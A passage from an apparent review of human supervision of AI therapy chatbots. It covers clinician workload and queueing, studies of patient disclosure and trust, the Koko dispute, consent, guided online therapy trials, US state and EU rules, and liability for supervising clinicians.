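Unattended time is also hard to measure in therapy. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that drives in a straight line until it reaches a tree and stops, so anyone can see when it needs help. A chatbot that has begun to agree with a patient's delusion keeps talking fluently, so the clinician may not know that the nine minutes are up. A clinician who distrusts the agent will check on it sooner, which shortens the unattended time even if the agent is doing well.

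Either the clinician or the software also has to decide which conversation the clinician sees next. Showing each in turn takes no effort, but may leave a patient in crisis waiting behind several who are fine. Letting the clinician choose from a summary of all the conversations works better but takes longer. Software can instead bring forward the patient who seems to need help most, provided it measures need well. Olsen and Goodrich compare a poor measure to a security system that reacts to movement and so keeps showing the guard footage of trees blowing in the wind. In therapy, software that reacts to violent language might repeatedly prioritize a patient who is writing a murder mystery.

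### When several patients need help together

The fan-out formula assumes that conversations need help one at a time. In practice, two patients may need the clinician in the same minute, and then nobody may need help for a while. If the nine minutes and the one minute are averages, and both vary at random, a clinician with ten conversations would be idle for about a sixth of the time, yet each request would still wait about two minutes on average for its one minute of attention.

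Takeovers on alert are rarer but longer. Suppose each conversation needs a takeover about once an hour, and the takeover lasts two minutes on average. The fan-out is 58/2 + 1 = 30. A standard queueing model with one clinician gives the following waits:

| Conversations | Share of the clinician's time spent on takeovers | Average wait | Patients who wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
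| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |

If *u* is the share of the clinician's time spent on takeovers, the average wait in minutes is 2*u*/(1 − *u*). Doubling the number of conversations from 10 to 20 raises *u* from 1/3 to 2/3 and quadruples the wait, from one minute to four. The clinician is still free for a third of the day, but filling that time with more patients would make the waits even longer.

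The model assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most takeovers are short and a few are long, and that the clinician answers calls in order and does nothing else. If every takeover lasted exactly two minutes, the average waits would be half as long. As a simplification, the model also allows a patient who is already waiting to trigger another call. If waiting patients could not do this, the average waits would be about 0.8 minutes with 10 conversations and 2.5 minutes with 20.

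Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Calls may bunch together in the evening, and a two-minute takeover is far too short for a patient who is planning suicide. If one such conversation takes 40 minutes, every other patient who needs help in that time has to wait unless someone else can step in. A clinic should therefore plan for its longest takeovers as well as its average ones.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait for a clinician. If two clinicians jointly cover 40 conversations and whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait falls from 4 minutes to 1.6 under the same assumptions. But the clinician who answers is less likely to know the patient, and so needs longer to catch up.

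### Sharing the load with software

Virtual reality exposure is a promising setting for supervising several patients at once, because the therapist often only needs to watch and adjust the scene. Paping's *Designing a Multiple patient VRET system* describes a system from Delft University of Technology for treating phobias over the internet. The therapist's desk has a separate monitor and set of controls for each patient, so that the therapist doesn't adjust the wrong person's scene. Every two minutes, the software prompts patients to report how anxious they are and combines their answers with their heart rate and skin conductance. An assistant near each patient can help if something goes wrong.

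If two patients need help at once, the therapist attends to one, and the software moves the other to a less frightening scene. The second patient gets an immediate response, but easing the scene whenever patients panic may end the exposure before their fear has subsided. A text chatbot has no equally simple way to make a conversation less distressing while the patient waits.

Paping discussed the idea with six therapists experienced in virtual reality treatment, then tested the automatic help with 27 students, who each acted as the therapist for three simulated patients. Paping calls the results of both studies encouraging. They suggest that the idea is worth developing, but a test with simulated patients can't show whether a therapist would notice distress that the sensors missed in one of three real patients.

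### Sharing the load with strangers

A clinic could also have non-clinicians operate an agent. In *Crowd of Oz* (Abbas, Khan and colleagues, 2020), workers from Amazon's online job marketplace spoke through Pepper, a humanoid robot, to someone with stress. The workers watched and listened through a live link and typed replies, and the robot spoke whichever arrived first.

An actress played the person with stress, a master's student, because the researchers did not want to risk harming a real student. She talked to the robot in 20 sessions of about 11 minutes, with one, two, four or eight workers at a time. The workers had instructions but no training in therapy.

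Adding workers reduced the robot's average delay from roughly 8.3 seconds with one worker to 4.1 with eight, or about 0.6 seconds per extra worker. Only the difference between one and eight workers was statistically significant. The quality of the conversation did not improve. Two psychologists gave the sessions average scores between 3.3 and 3.9 out of 7, with the highest average for a single worker.

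More workers also brought new problems. Only 102 of the 245 participants stayed until the end of their session. Software replaced those who left with people from a waiting room, where they could read the conversation so far. Some replacements still said hello mid-conversation or asked the actress to repeat herself. Two workers were rude or wrote nonsense, and one had the robot ask, "who cares about your studies?" Another worker made up for this with a sympathetic reply, but only after the actress had heard the insult.

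An average session cost $4.93 with one worker and $18.00 with eight, or about $26 and $96 an hour. At the higher price, a clinic would probably do better to hire and train one person who stays for the whole session.

Abbas and colleagues suggest training the workers in reflective listening. They also suggest having the robot say "let me think about that" while the workers type, and waiting about six seconds for several replies so that software can choose the best one. Together, these two changes would make the robot sound more thoughtful and could filter out an insulting reply.

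A clinician would still be needed. Workers asked about the actress's age and whether she had a partner, and one group told her that God was always with her. A clinician overseeing the workers would have to either read each reply before the robot spoke it, which adds to the delay, or let the replies through and watch for bad ones.

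## Effects of human control on patients: disclosure, trust and treatment results

Patients may write differently if they know a therapist can read every message. For example, someone who would tell a chatbot about a relapse might not mention it if the therapist will see it, and the therapist can't help with a danger that the patient never mentions. Human control can therefore affect patients even in sessions where the therapist does not intervene, and part of its effect depends on who patients believe is reading their messages.

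### Who patients think is listening

In the best-known experiment on this question, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with a virtual woman on a screen. The character began with small talk, asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of.

The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group, a hidden operator actually controlled the character in some interviews, and software controlled it in the rest. This design separates the effect of believing a person is listening from the effect of having a human operator.

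| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | A person really operated it | Software really operated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Effort to make a good impression | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Usability of the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

People who thought they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged and tried less hard to impress. Whether a person was actually operating the system had no detectable effect on either measure. It affected only the usability rating, probably because the software made more mistakes than a human operator did.

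Participants' beliefs about who controlled the character had a modest effect. The paper gives an effect size of 0.75 for fear of being judged, but its averages imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it gives for impression management. The researchers analysed at most 145 interviews. They left out sessions in which the software failed or the operator had learned what the participant believed, as well as everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. These disbelievers seem to have made up roughly a quarter of all participants, so the people who remained may have been unusually trusting.

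These questionnaires measured how people felt about opening up, not what they revealed. A fuller account by Lucas and colleagues, published the same year, adds some evidence about behaviour. People who believed they were talking to software displayed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. One participant who believed there was an operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

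This experiment compared one virtual character described in two ways, and nobody in it talked to a human therapist. Kim, Park and Robert (2019), in *Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing*, nevertheless cite it as showing that patients disclose more to virtual therapists than to human ones. The experiment is more relevant to a clinic deciding whether to have a person operate its existing agent.

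The researchers also promised everyone anonymity. In treatment, a clinician knows who the patient is, keeps records and will see them again, so patients could fear being judged more than the study's participants did. They could also fear it less, because a patient may trust a familiar therapist more than a stranger in another room.

Later studies have not found that people generally tell machines more than they tell other people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of self-disclosure in which the agent and the human partner behaved alike. The average difference was close to zero (0.025 standard deviations), with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.21. The top of that range is little more than half the 2014 effect. However, the studies involved healthy adults, and the review's search ended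 in February 2024, so the result is weak evidence about patients or recent language models.

An experiment about mental health suggests the opposite. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. People were most willing to confide in a doctor face to face (4.78 on average), less willing with a doctor in a text chat (4.23) and least willing with a chatbot (3.85). The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and people who chatted with the doctor tended to agree (5.12 out of 7) that they had chatted with a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of seeing a doctor in person than about the effect of human control of an agent.

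The two experiments' results may differ because people want different things from a listener. Someone ashamed of their drinking may prefer a listener that can't judge them, while someone who has begun to hear voices may want one who can intervene.

Patients don't always benefit from saying more. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, interviewees told a chatbot more about themselves than was wise. When the researchers let them edit the transcript afterwards with help from AI, they revealed less identifying information, and their answers remained useful. A therapy service could let patients remove a friend's name before the therapist reads a conversation.

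### Weighing protection against silence

Oversight can protect patients even if it makes some of them say less. In an invented example, 100 patients of a service have suicidal thoughts. If nobody is watching, 60 tell the chatbot, and its automatic response connects half of them, or 30 patients, with help. If patients know that a clinician is watching, only 50 tell the chatbot, but the clinician connects 80% of them, or 40 patients, with help. At these rates, supervision gets help to more patients as long as at least 38 still tell the chatbot.

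Varadarajan and colleagues found that some people turn to AI because they fear how a professional would react, so supervision could reduce disclosure most among the patients who most need help. If alerts fall after a clinic introduces supervision, patients may be safer, or they may have stopped disclosing suicidal thoughts, so the clinic should not assume the fall is an improvement. An occasional confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts could help show which is true, although patients may hold back there too.

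### The same reply under another name

People's beliefs about who is behind an agent's answers also change how they receive them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on topics such as giving up smoking and agoraphobia. Each group was told that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from an AI whose answers a doctor had revised.

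In two experiments, people rated answers that ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. They rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic when the label named only a doctor, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, they were also more willing to follow advice labelled as a doctor's. People rated answers labelled as AI supervised by a doctor no better than those labelled as AI alone, even though the supervised label was the accurate one.

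The pattern is similar for emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI. Participants found the reply more supportive if they thought it came from a human, and less supportive if they suspected that the human had used AI. A patient who guesses that AI drafted a therapist's message may therefore see the therapist as less caring, even if the therapist reviewed the wording carefully.

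Telling patients that an AI wrote a reply does not necessarily make it less effective than a human one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the two did equally well when both were accurately labelled. The same paper describes a 25-minute conversation in which opening up about feelings helped people whether they thought their partner was human or AI.

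Even so, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people given a choice tend to pick the human. In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, most participants (11 people) found AI agents without any human involvement unacceptable. Many of them wanted to use the agent alongside sessions with a therapist, which is different from wanting a therapist to check the agent's messages.

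Most of these experiments used single replies or imagined situations, but a pilot study in Cambridge came closer to therapy. In *Perceptions of Chatbots in Therapy*, Bell, Wood and Sarkar (2019) gave ten people with symptoms of stress two half-hour sessions of typed cognitive behavioural therapy. Five talked to a human therapist. The other five thought they were talking to a chatbot, but a psychotherapist and a researcher chose its replies from a script.

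The chatbot group rated their sessions as less smooth (5.0 out of 7, compared with 6.1) and less enjoyable. The groups did not differ significantly in how easily people felt they could share. According to the paper's abstract, people also found the chatbot less useful, but both groups gave the same median usefulness rating.

With five people in each group, one talkative or irritable participant can noticeably change an average. The published significance test for smoothness also seems to treat each person's two sessions as coming from different people. With five independent scores per group and the same spread, the difference in smoothness would no longer be significant.

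Even a larger version of this study could not separate the effect of believing the chatbot was a machine from the effect of its scripted replies. A person controlled the conversation in both groups, but only the therapist could write freely. When one participant complained that the chatbot gave "standard answers", the script was a more likely cause than the belief that a machine had written them. To isolate the effect of belief, the researchers would have needed a third group who knew that a therapist was choosing lines from the script.

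### Strangers at the controls and companions on the screen

A patient may also feel less in charge of an agent that somebody else operates. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine four versions of a household robot and rate, from 1 to 5, how much control they would feel. Their statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot the user operates, 2.5 for one the user has taught, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one and 1.4 for one an outside professional operates.

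Yang and colleagues conclude that a third party reduces the feeling of control more than autonomy does, but they count the autonomous robot's manufacturer as a third party. The survey results for the autonomous robot and the professionally operated one were almost the same, so they don't suggest that adding an operator reduces the feeling of control further.

Trust made a large difference. For people who trusted the operator, the predicted rating for the professionally operated robot rose from 1.4 to 2.6. Some also preferred a human operator for a robot that played board games with their sick mother, because they thought a person would make her less lonely. Nobody in the survey used a robot or received therapy, but if the result also applies to therapy patients, they should feel more in control when their own therapist operates the agent than when an employee they have never met does.

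A clinician can also stay in charge while the agent plays a smaller part. *When I see Jodie, I feel relaxed* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated character that accompanies a patient to therapy, as a friend or carer sometimes does. Fourteen adults who had recently felt anxious or depressed, but had no diagnosis, told the character, Jodie, about their moods for a week. Jodie then joined each of them for a single Zoom session with a therapist.

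Before the therapist arrived, the character, Jodie, asked how the person was feeling. During the session, Jodie only nodded and changed expression. It spoke again when the therapist ended the session with an agreed phrase, "Thank you for coming today." The therapist had very little to operate, so said afterwards that Jodie had needed no management.

Participants talked to Jodie for about three minutes on the first day and six on the seventh. Many said that seeing a familiar face made them less nervous before the session, and the therapist found them less defensive than most new clients. But the study had no comparison group, so a week of practice at describing their feelings might have had the same effect without Jodie in the session. The only therapist had also helped design the sessions, so they were not an independent judge.

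Jodie's fixed dialogue, which a therapist had checked in advance, frustrated some participants. One tried to explain why they felt anxious, but the character kept asking for a number from 1 to 9. Another wished that Jodie had reminded them, in front of the therapist, of something they had said on Wednesday. Patients might be grateful for such a reminder if they had asked for it, but a patient who thought the earlier conversation was private might never confide in the character again.

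### Hiding the person behind the machine

Given the results of the 2014 experiment, a clinic might be tempted to have a clinician listen in secret. This could protect patients without reducing disclosure if they hold back only because they believe someone is listening. Gratch and colleagues did something similar to some of their participants, who thought they were talking to software while an operator in another room heard every word.

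The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows researchers to deceive participants if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. They may not deceive participants about anything likely to cause pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. Gratch and colleagues debriefed their participants after the interview.

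A clinic would struggle to meet these conditions. It can seldom show that treatment requires a hidden operator, since patients in AVATAR therapy know that their therapist is speaking, and the children in the Fine Art Miracles groups could see the therapist's tablet. In a long treatment, there is also no obvious time to explain the operator's role. The patient can't take back what they reveal, and the person who hears it may act on it, for example by telephoning a relative or arranging a hospital admission.

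Monitoring would also be hard to keep secret, because the interventions that justify it would reveal it. Once a clinician calls about something the patient has told only the machine, the patient knows that someone was listening and may doubt later promises of privacy.

Young children are a partial exception to the need for disclosure. A therapist need not interrupt a game to explain who makes the robot talk, any more than a puppeteer needs to interrupt a show. But the child's parents should know, and a child who asks directly should get a true answer.

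### The Koko dispute

A human sender can also conceal that a machine drafted a message. Koko is an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an early large language model, to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, and human helpers could send, edit or discard them.

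Morris wrote that recipients rated messages written with AI higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. Morris explained that the feature stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. Morris replied that the helpers had chosen to use the drafts and that the messages carried a note saying they were written in collaboration with Koko's bot. He also argued that the law did not require informed consent for the test. Critics objected that people seeking help in a crisis deserved more protection than an ordinary product test provides.

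If every message carried the note, Koko did not completely hide its use of AI. But a note on a reply reaches people after they have asked for help, too late to choose a purely human service, and it doesn't explain that the company is comparing two kinds of support. The claim that the messages failed once people knew about the AI rests on Morris's posts, not a published trial, although it fits what Rubin and colleagues found.

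### What a patient should know before starting

Saying that "a clinician supervises this chatbot" leaves out most of what a patient needs to know. Consent should separately cover who can read the conversation, who can change the agent's words and who can speak through it. A clinic might put it like this:

| What the person can do | What the clinic could tell the patient |
|---|---|
| Read | "Your therapist can read everything you write here and usually does so on Mondays. Nobody reads it at night." |
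| Alter | "A nurse checks the chatbot's advice about medication and may change it before you see it." |
| Speak | "If we are worried about you, a clinician may join the chat. You will see their name when they do." |

The clinic should also explain what would make someone intervene and what they might do, including whether they might contact a relative or the emergency services. The patient should know how to reach a person without waiting for an alert, and what treatment they can have if they refuse supervision. The clinic should tell the patient about any change to the arrangement in advance, for instance if it will stop reviewing messages at weekends.

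Patients also need to know that people outside the clinic may read their conversations. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls the privacy of chatbots illusory. In the United States, conversations with general-purpose chatbots lack the protection given to medical records, courts can demand them, and companies may use them to train new models.

Some patients will still want to think aloud without their therapist reading what they write. A clinic could offer a private mode in which only software checks for danger, and tell patients clearly that no clinician is watching. This would preserve some of the candour seen in the 2014 experiment without deceiving anyone, but the patient would lose the protection of a human reader.

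### Whether human support improves results

The best evidence on whether human support makes a digital treatment more effective comes from internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through online lessons and exercises. They do this either alone (unguided) or with encouragement and feedback from a therapist or coach, often for a few minutes a week (guided).

In 2012, Derek Richards and Thomas Richardson pooled trials of computer-based treatments for depression and calculated an effect size for each kind of treatment relative to a control group.

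| Human support | Effect on depression | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| From a therapist | 0.78 | 28% |
| From administrative staff | 0.58 | 38% |
| None | 0.36 | 74% |

These figures overstate what support adds, because they come from different trials of different programmes. Harald Baumeister and colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by pooling trials that compared guided and unguided treatment directly. Guidance improved symptoms by a further 0.27 standard deviations and multiplied the odds of finishing by about 2.8. If 40% of people would finish alone, about 65% would finish with guidance. More qualified guides did not do significantly better than less qualified ones in the few trials that compared them.

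The advantage of guidance also depends on how ill people are. In 2021, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues analysed the individual records of 9,751 people with depression from 39 trials. After treatment, people with guidance scored 0.8 points lower than those without it on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. This difference is small, and the researchers found no evidence of one after six or twelve months. Guidance added little for people with mild symptoms, but those who began with a score above 9 did better with it. A clinic short of staff could therefore give guidance first to patients with moderate or severe depression and let those with mild symptoms start alone.

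It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. A chatbot can do part of a guide's job by reminding patients to practise and responding to what they write, so a human may add less. The trials of Therabot, AVATAR therapy and DREAM can't settle this, because none randomly assigned patients to the same agent with or without a clinician.

### Guidance is different from override

Trials of guided therapy are not evidence for real-time override, because a guide works on the patient's motivation. In 2011, David Mohr and colleagues proposed that people keep going with an online programme partly because they feel accountable to someone they trust, who expects them to log in and will notice if they don't. Patients can feel this accountability only if they know about the guide. The lessons are fixed and can't suddenly give dangerous advice, so the guide doesn't have to read anything in real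 time.

A clinician with an override can block a chatbot's message before the patient sees it, such as advice to skip lunch meant for a patient with an eating disorder. This may prevent serious harm, but the patient may never know it happened, and it gives them no encouragement or reason to continue treatment. A friendly coach who phones every week may keep the patient in treatment without ever seeing the chatbot's messages.

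Support and override also need trials of very different sizes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the 0.27 that Baumeister and colleagues found for guidance, a trial needs about 215 people in each group. If 1% of patients came to serious harm with an unsupervised chatbot and override halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A trial large enough to show that a clinician's support relieves depression could therefore easily fail to detect a reduction in harm from the clinician's override.

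## Legal duties and responsibility for a supervised agent

Since 2025, lawmakers in several American states have passed laws on AI in psychotherapy without waiting for trials of that size. These laws differ sharply on what a clinician's supervision makes lawful. A therapist in Nevada who approves every one of a chatbot's messages probably still breaks the law, while Utah allows a company to offer a mental health chatbot with no clinician in the conversation.

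*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but some of these states' laws fall short of a ban. According to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), Tennessee only forbids advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Colorado and Rhode Island let an agent talk to patients under certain conditions.

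| State | In force | May AI itself hold a therapeutic conversation? | Must a clinician approve the output before the patient sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI | No |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No | Approval doesn't make it lawful |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No | In effect yes, because AI may not address the patient directly |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Yes, with a professional's own patient who consents | The law sets no time for oversight |
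| Vermont | June 2026 | Only if a professional reviews and approves the service | The law sets no time for approval |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Only while a professional takes part in real time | Not for conversation, but recommendations and treatment plans need approval |

### What each state allows

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or take part directly in therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy. AI may generate treatment recommendations only if the professional reviews and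 approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is stricter for clinicians. It forbids them to use AI "in connection with" care they provide directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks but must check any session notes it produces. Clinicians who break these rules face discipline by their licensing board. A company that offers an AI system specifically programmed to do a therapist's work faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

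Utah regulates the chatbot's supplier instead. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require the chatbot to disclose that it is not human before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The supplier also gets a defence against a charge of unlicensed practice if it files and follows a written safety policy. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, and how the supplier responds "in real time" to an acute risk of physical harm. The law doesn't require a person to make that response, so an automatic referral to a crisis line might be enough.

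Human control could also take an agent outside Utah's law, which covers only generative AI that works "with limited or no human oversight". If a clinician approves all messages, the supplier could argue that the disclosure rules don't apply, although a patient may want to know that software drafted them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* is the only one of these laws to make the timing of supervision decisive. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only during a real-time interaction that also includes the professional. The law excludes "a review of an interaction after the interaction has occurred". A chatbot could therefore lead an exercise while the therapist and patient talk on a video call, but not overnight with the therapist reading the transcript the next morning. The law also requires "active participation", so it is less clear whether a therapist may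 watch in silence, as the physicians in the Boston study of AMIE mostly did.

The midnight conversation might still be lawful under an exemption for tools that provide coaching, therapeutic homework, mood monitoring or similar help. Such a tool must not diagnose or treat a mental disorder, and must make clear that it doesn't replace clinical care. Grow Therapy's coach, which helps patients practise skills between sessions, looks more like such a tool than a therapist. But helping a patient practise facing a phobia is arguably treatment, even if the company calls it something else.

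The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) allows a professional to let AI talk to a patient they have agreed to treat, if the patient consents. The professional is responsible for "reasonable therapeutic oversight", which could mean anything from reading each message to a weekly check. AI may not determine treatment plans. However, *Rhode Island*, a summary by the law firm Orrick, appears to list a second provision that bans direct therapeutic interaction by AI outright, so a clinic shouldn't rely on this Act alone.

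The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a professional use AI tools if the professional reviews and approves "any mental health services". That phrase could refer to every message or to the service as a whole. The second reading fits better with the provision's coverage of federally authorised digital treatments that a professional prescribes or recommends, since professionals who prescribe an app don't expect to approve each screen. But the law's stated purpose is to stop AI from delivering care independently, which favours closer review.

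Maine's law took effect in July 2026. It also restricts therapy to licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

New York has concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Moen found twelve laws, including New York's 2025 law, that require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services and tell them that they are talking to AI. In October 2026, the governor signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the attorney general sue the developer, not a clinician.

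California's legislature passed a bill, similar to Illinois's law, that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). The governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*). A 2025 California law already forbids developers from implying that a licensed professional provides an AI system's output (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*).

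### Four arrangements under the Illinois law

The Illinois law doesn't mention override, takeover or sampling, so its effect on each arrangement depends on how a court or regulator interprets its more general terms.

| Arrangement | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist speaks through an avatar | Lawful | Whether AI may alter the therapist's voice |
| A clinician approves each message | Uncertain | Whether AI may draft therapeutic messages |
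| A clinician takes over on alert | Unlawful if the agent provides therapy | Whether the agent counts as self-help |
| A clinician reviews a sample | Unlawful if the agent provides therapy | Whether the agent counts as self-help |

A therapist who speaks through an avatar is conducting the therapy, as the law requires. If the therapist presses buttons that play prepared recordings, no AI may be involved. AVATAR therapy is harder to classify because software converts the therapist's voice. If that software counts as AI, the therapist may use it only for administrative or supplementary support, and the law's definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication. A literal reading would therefore forbid an AI voice changer even though the therapist chooses every word. A court might instead treat the software as a kind of microphone, which would fit the law's purpose better.

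The law is least clear when a therapist approves each message that AI drafts. The Illinois General Assembly expressly allowed AI to draft messages about logistics if they contain no therapeutic advice, which implies that AI may not draft therapeutic messages. But it also allowed AI to generate therapeutic recommendations that a professional reviews and approves. Read together, these provisions could mean that AI may suggest a treatment to the therapist but may not write the therapist's reply to the patient, or that the therapist may send any draft they have properly approved.

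Under either reading, the clinician has to approve a message before the patient sees it, since a draft that goes straight to the patient is direct interaction. A system that sends each draft unless the clinician objects within ten seconds would probably not meet this requirement, because silence does not count as review and approval.

The ban on detecting emotions poses a legal problem even when a clinician controls every word. It would seem to cover the robot that Nagae and Lee tested, which read children's faces, and Kearns's drafting tool, which estimates how a patient feels. A therapist's correction wouldn't avoid the ban, because the software has already detected the emotion.

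Takeover on alert is unlawful if the conversations before the alert are therapy, because the law bars licensed professionals from allowing them and companies from offering them. The alert itself may also be unlawful, because it arguably detects a mental state, suicidal intent, and the law has no exception for emergencies. A fixed questionnaire that alerts a clinician to certain answers would be legally safer than a language model, but it would miss patients who disclose a plan only in conversation. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted this result, and a regulator could avoid it by reading "detect" narrowly.

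Sampled review fails for the same reason as takeover, and more clearly, because no clinician is involved in most of the conversations. The law exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so a company might call its agent a wellness coach. That label is less convincing if a therapist assigns the agent as part of treatment and reads the results.

The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on how licensed professionals use AI don't clearly apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the general ban would also stop psychiatrists from offering any therapy, which can't be what lawmakers intended. Nevada avoids the problem by naming psychiatrists among the clinicians its law covers.

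### Device rules in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a device, while one sold to help people relax may fall under the agency's lenient policy for low-risk wellness products, even if it uses the same language model.

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then how the risks would change if it were available without a prescription or if children used it. The committee only advises the FDA, so the meeting created no new duty for clinicians or developers.

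The FDA already has a category for prescription software that delivers behavioural therapy alongside "clinician supervised outpatient treatment", and it gives some idea of what supervision could mean. The clinician supervises the patient's treatment as a whole and need not approve each exercise. That is reasonable for fixed lessons, which the agency can examine in advance, but it is a weaker safeguard for a chatbot that can write something new to every patient.

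Federal law excludes from device regulation some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. A drafting tool that shows the therapist why it suggests a reply has a better claim to this exclusion than one that shows only the reply. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

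Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with oversight more explicitly, requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before anyone sees it, so takeover and even sampled review might comply if the overseer could prevent or reduce harm.

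Not every therapy chatbot is high-risk. The category includes AI medical devices that must be assessed by an outside body before sale, and systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A robot that infers a child's emotions from their face could therefore be high-risk even if a chatbot that reads typed messages is not.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A clinic choosing a system should check the latest amended text for the date that applies to that system.

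### Blame for errors a clinician could not catch

Suppose a nurse has 20 seconds to check each chatbot message and mistakenly approves one that tells a patient to stop taking lithium, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The record shows that the nurse approved the message, but not that the screen left out the patient's medication list or that the queue was growing quickly.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, even if they had little real control, and so protect the company that built it.

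In a well-known example from Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety operator was looking at a phone. American crash investigators faulted the operator, but also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The nurse has a better excuse than the operator because the nurse was reading the messages.

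Professional guidance puts much of the responsibility on the clinician. In June 2025, the American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services. It advises them to evaluate AI output critically and holds them responsible for the final decision. The association's November 2025 health advisory is mainly for the public, developers and policymakers, so it adds little about how much a supervising psychologist must read.

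There are good reasons to hold a named professional responsible for care. Patients can't inspect a clinic's staffing or a developer's tests, but a clinician can refuse an unsafe arrangement. The nurse's lawyer might argue that any reasonable nurse with 20 seconds to review the lithium message would have missed it. The patient's lawyer could reply that a reasonable nurse would never have agreed to approve messages at that speed.

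That reply is fair to a psychologist who owns the practice and chose the chatbot, but less fair to a junior nurse who would lose their job by refusing. The nurse should be held responsible for what they could control, such as skipping messages or failing to report that the queue was too long. The employer should be held responsible for the workload, and the developer for a screen that hid the medication list.

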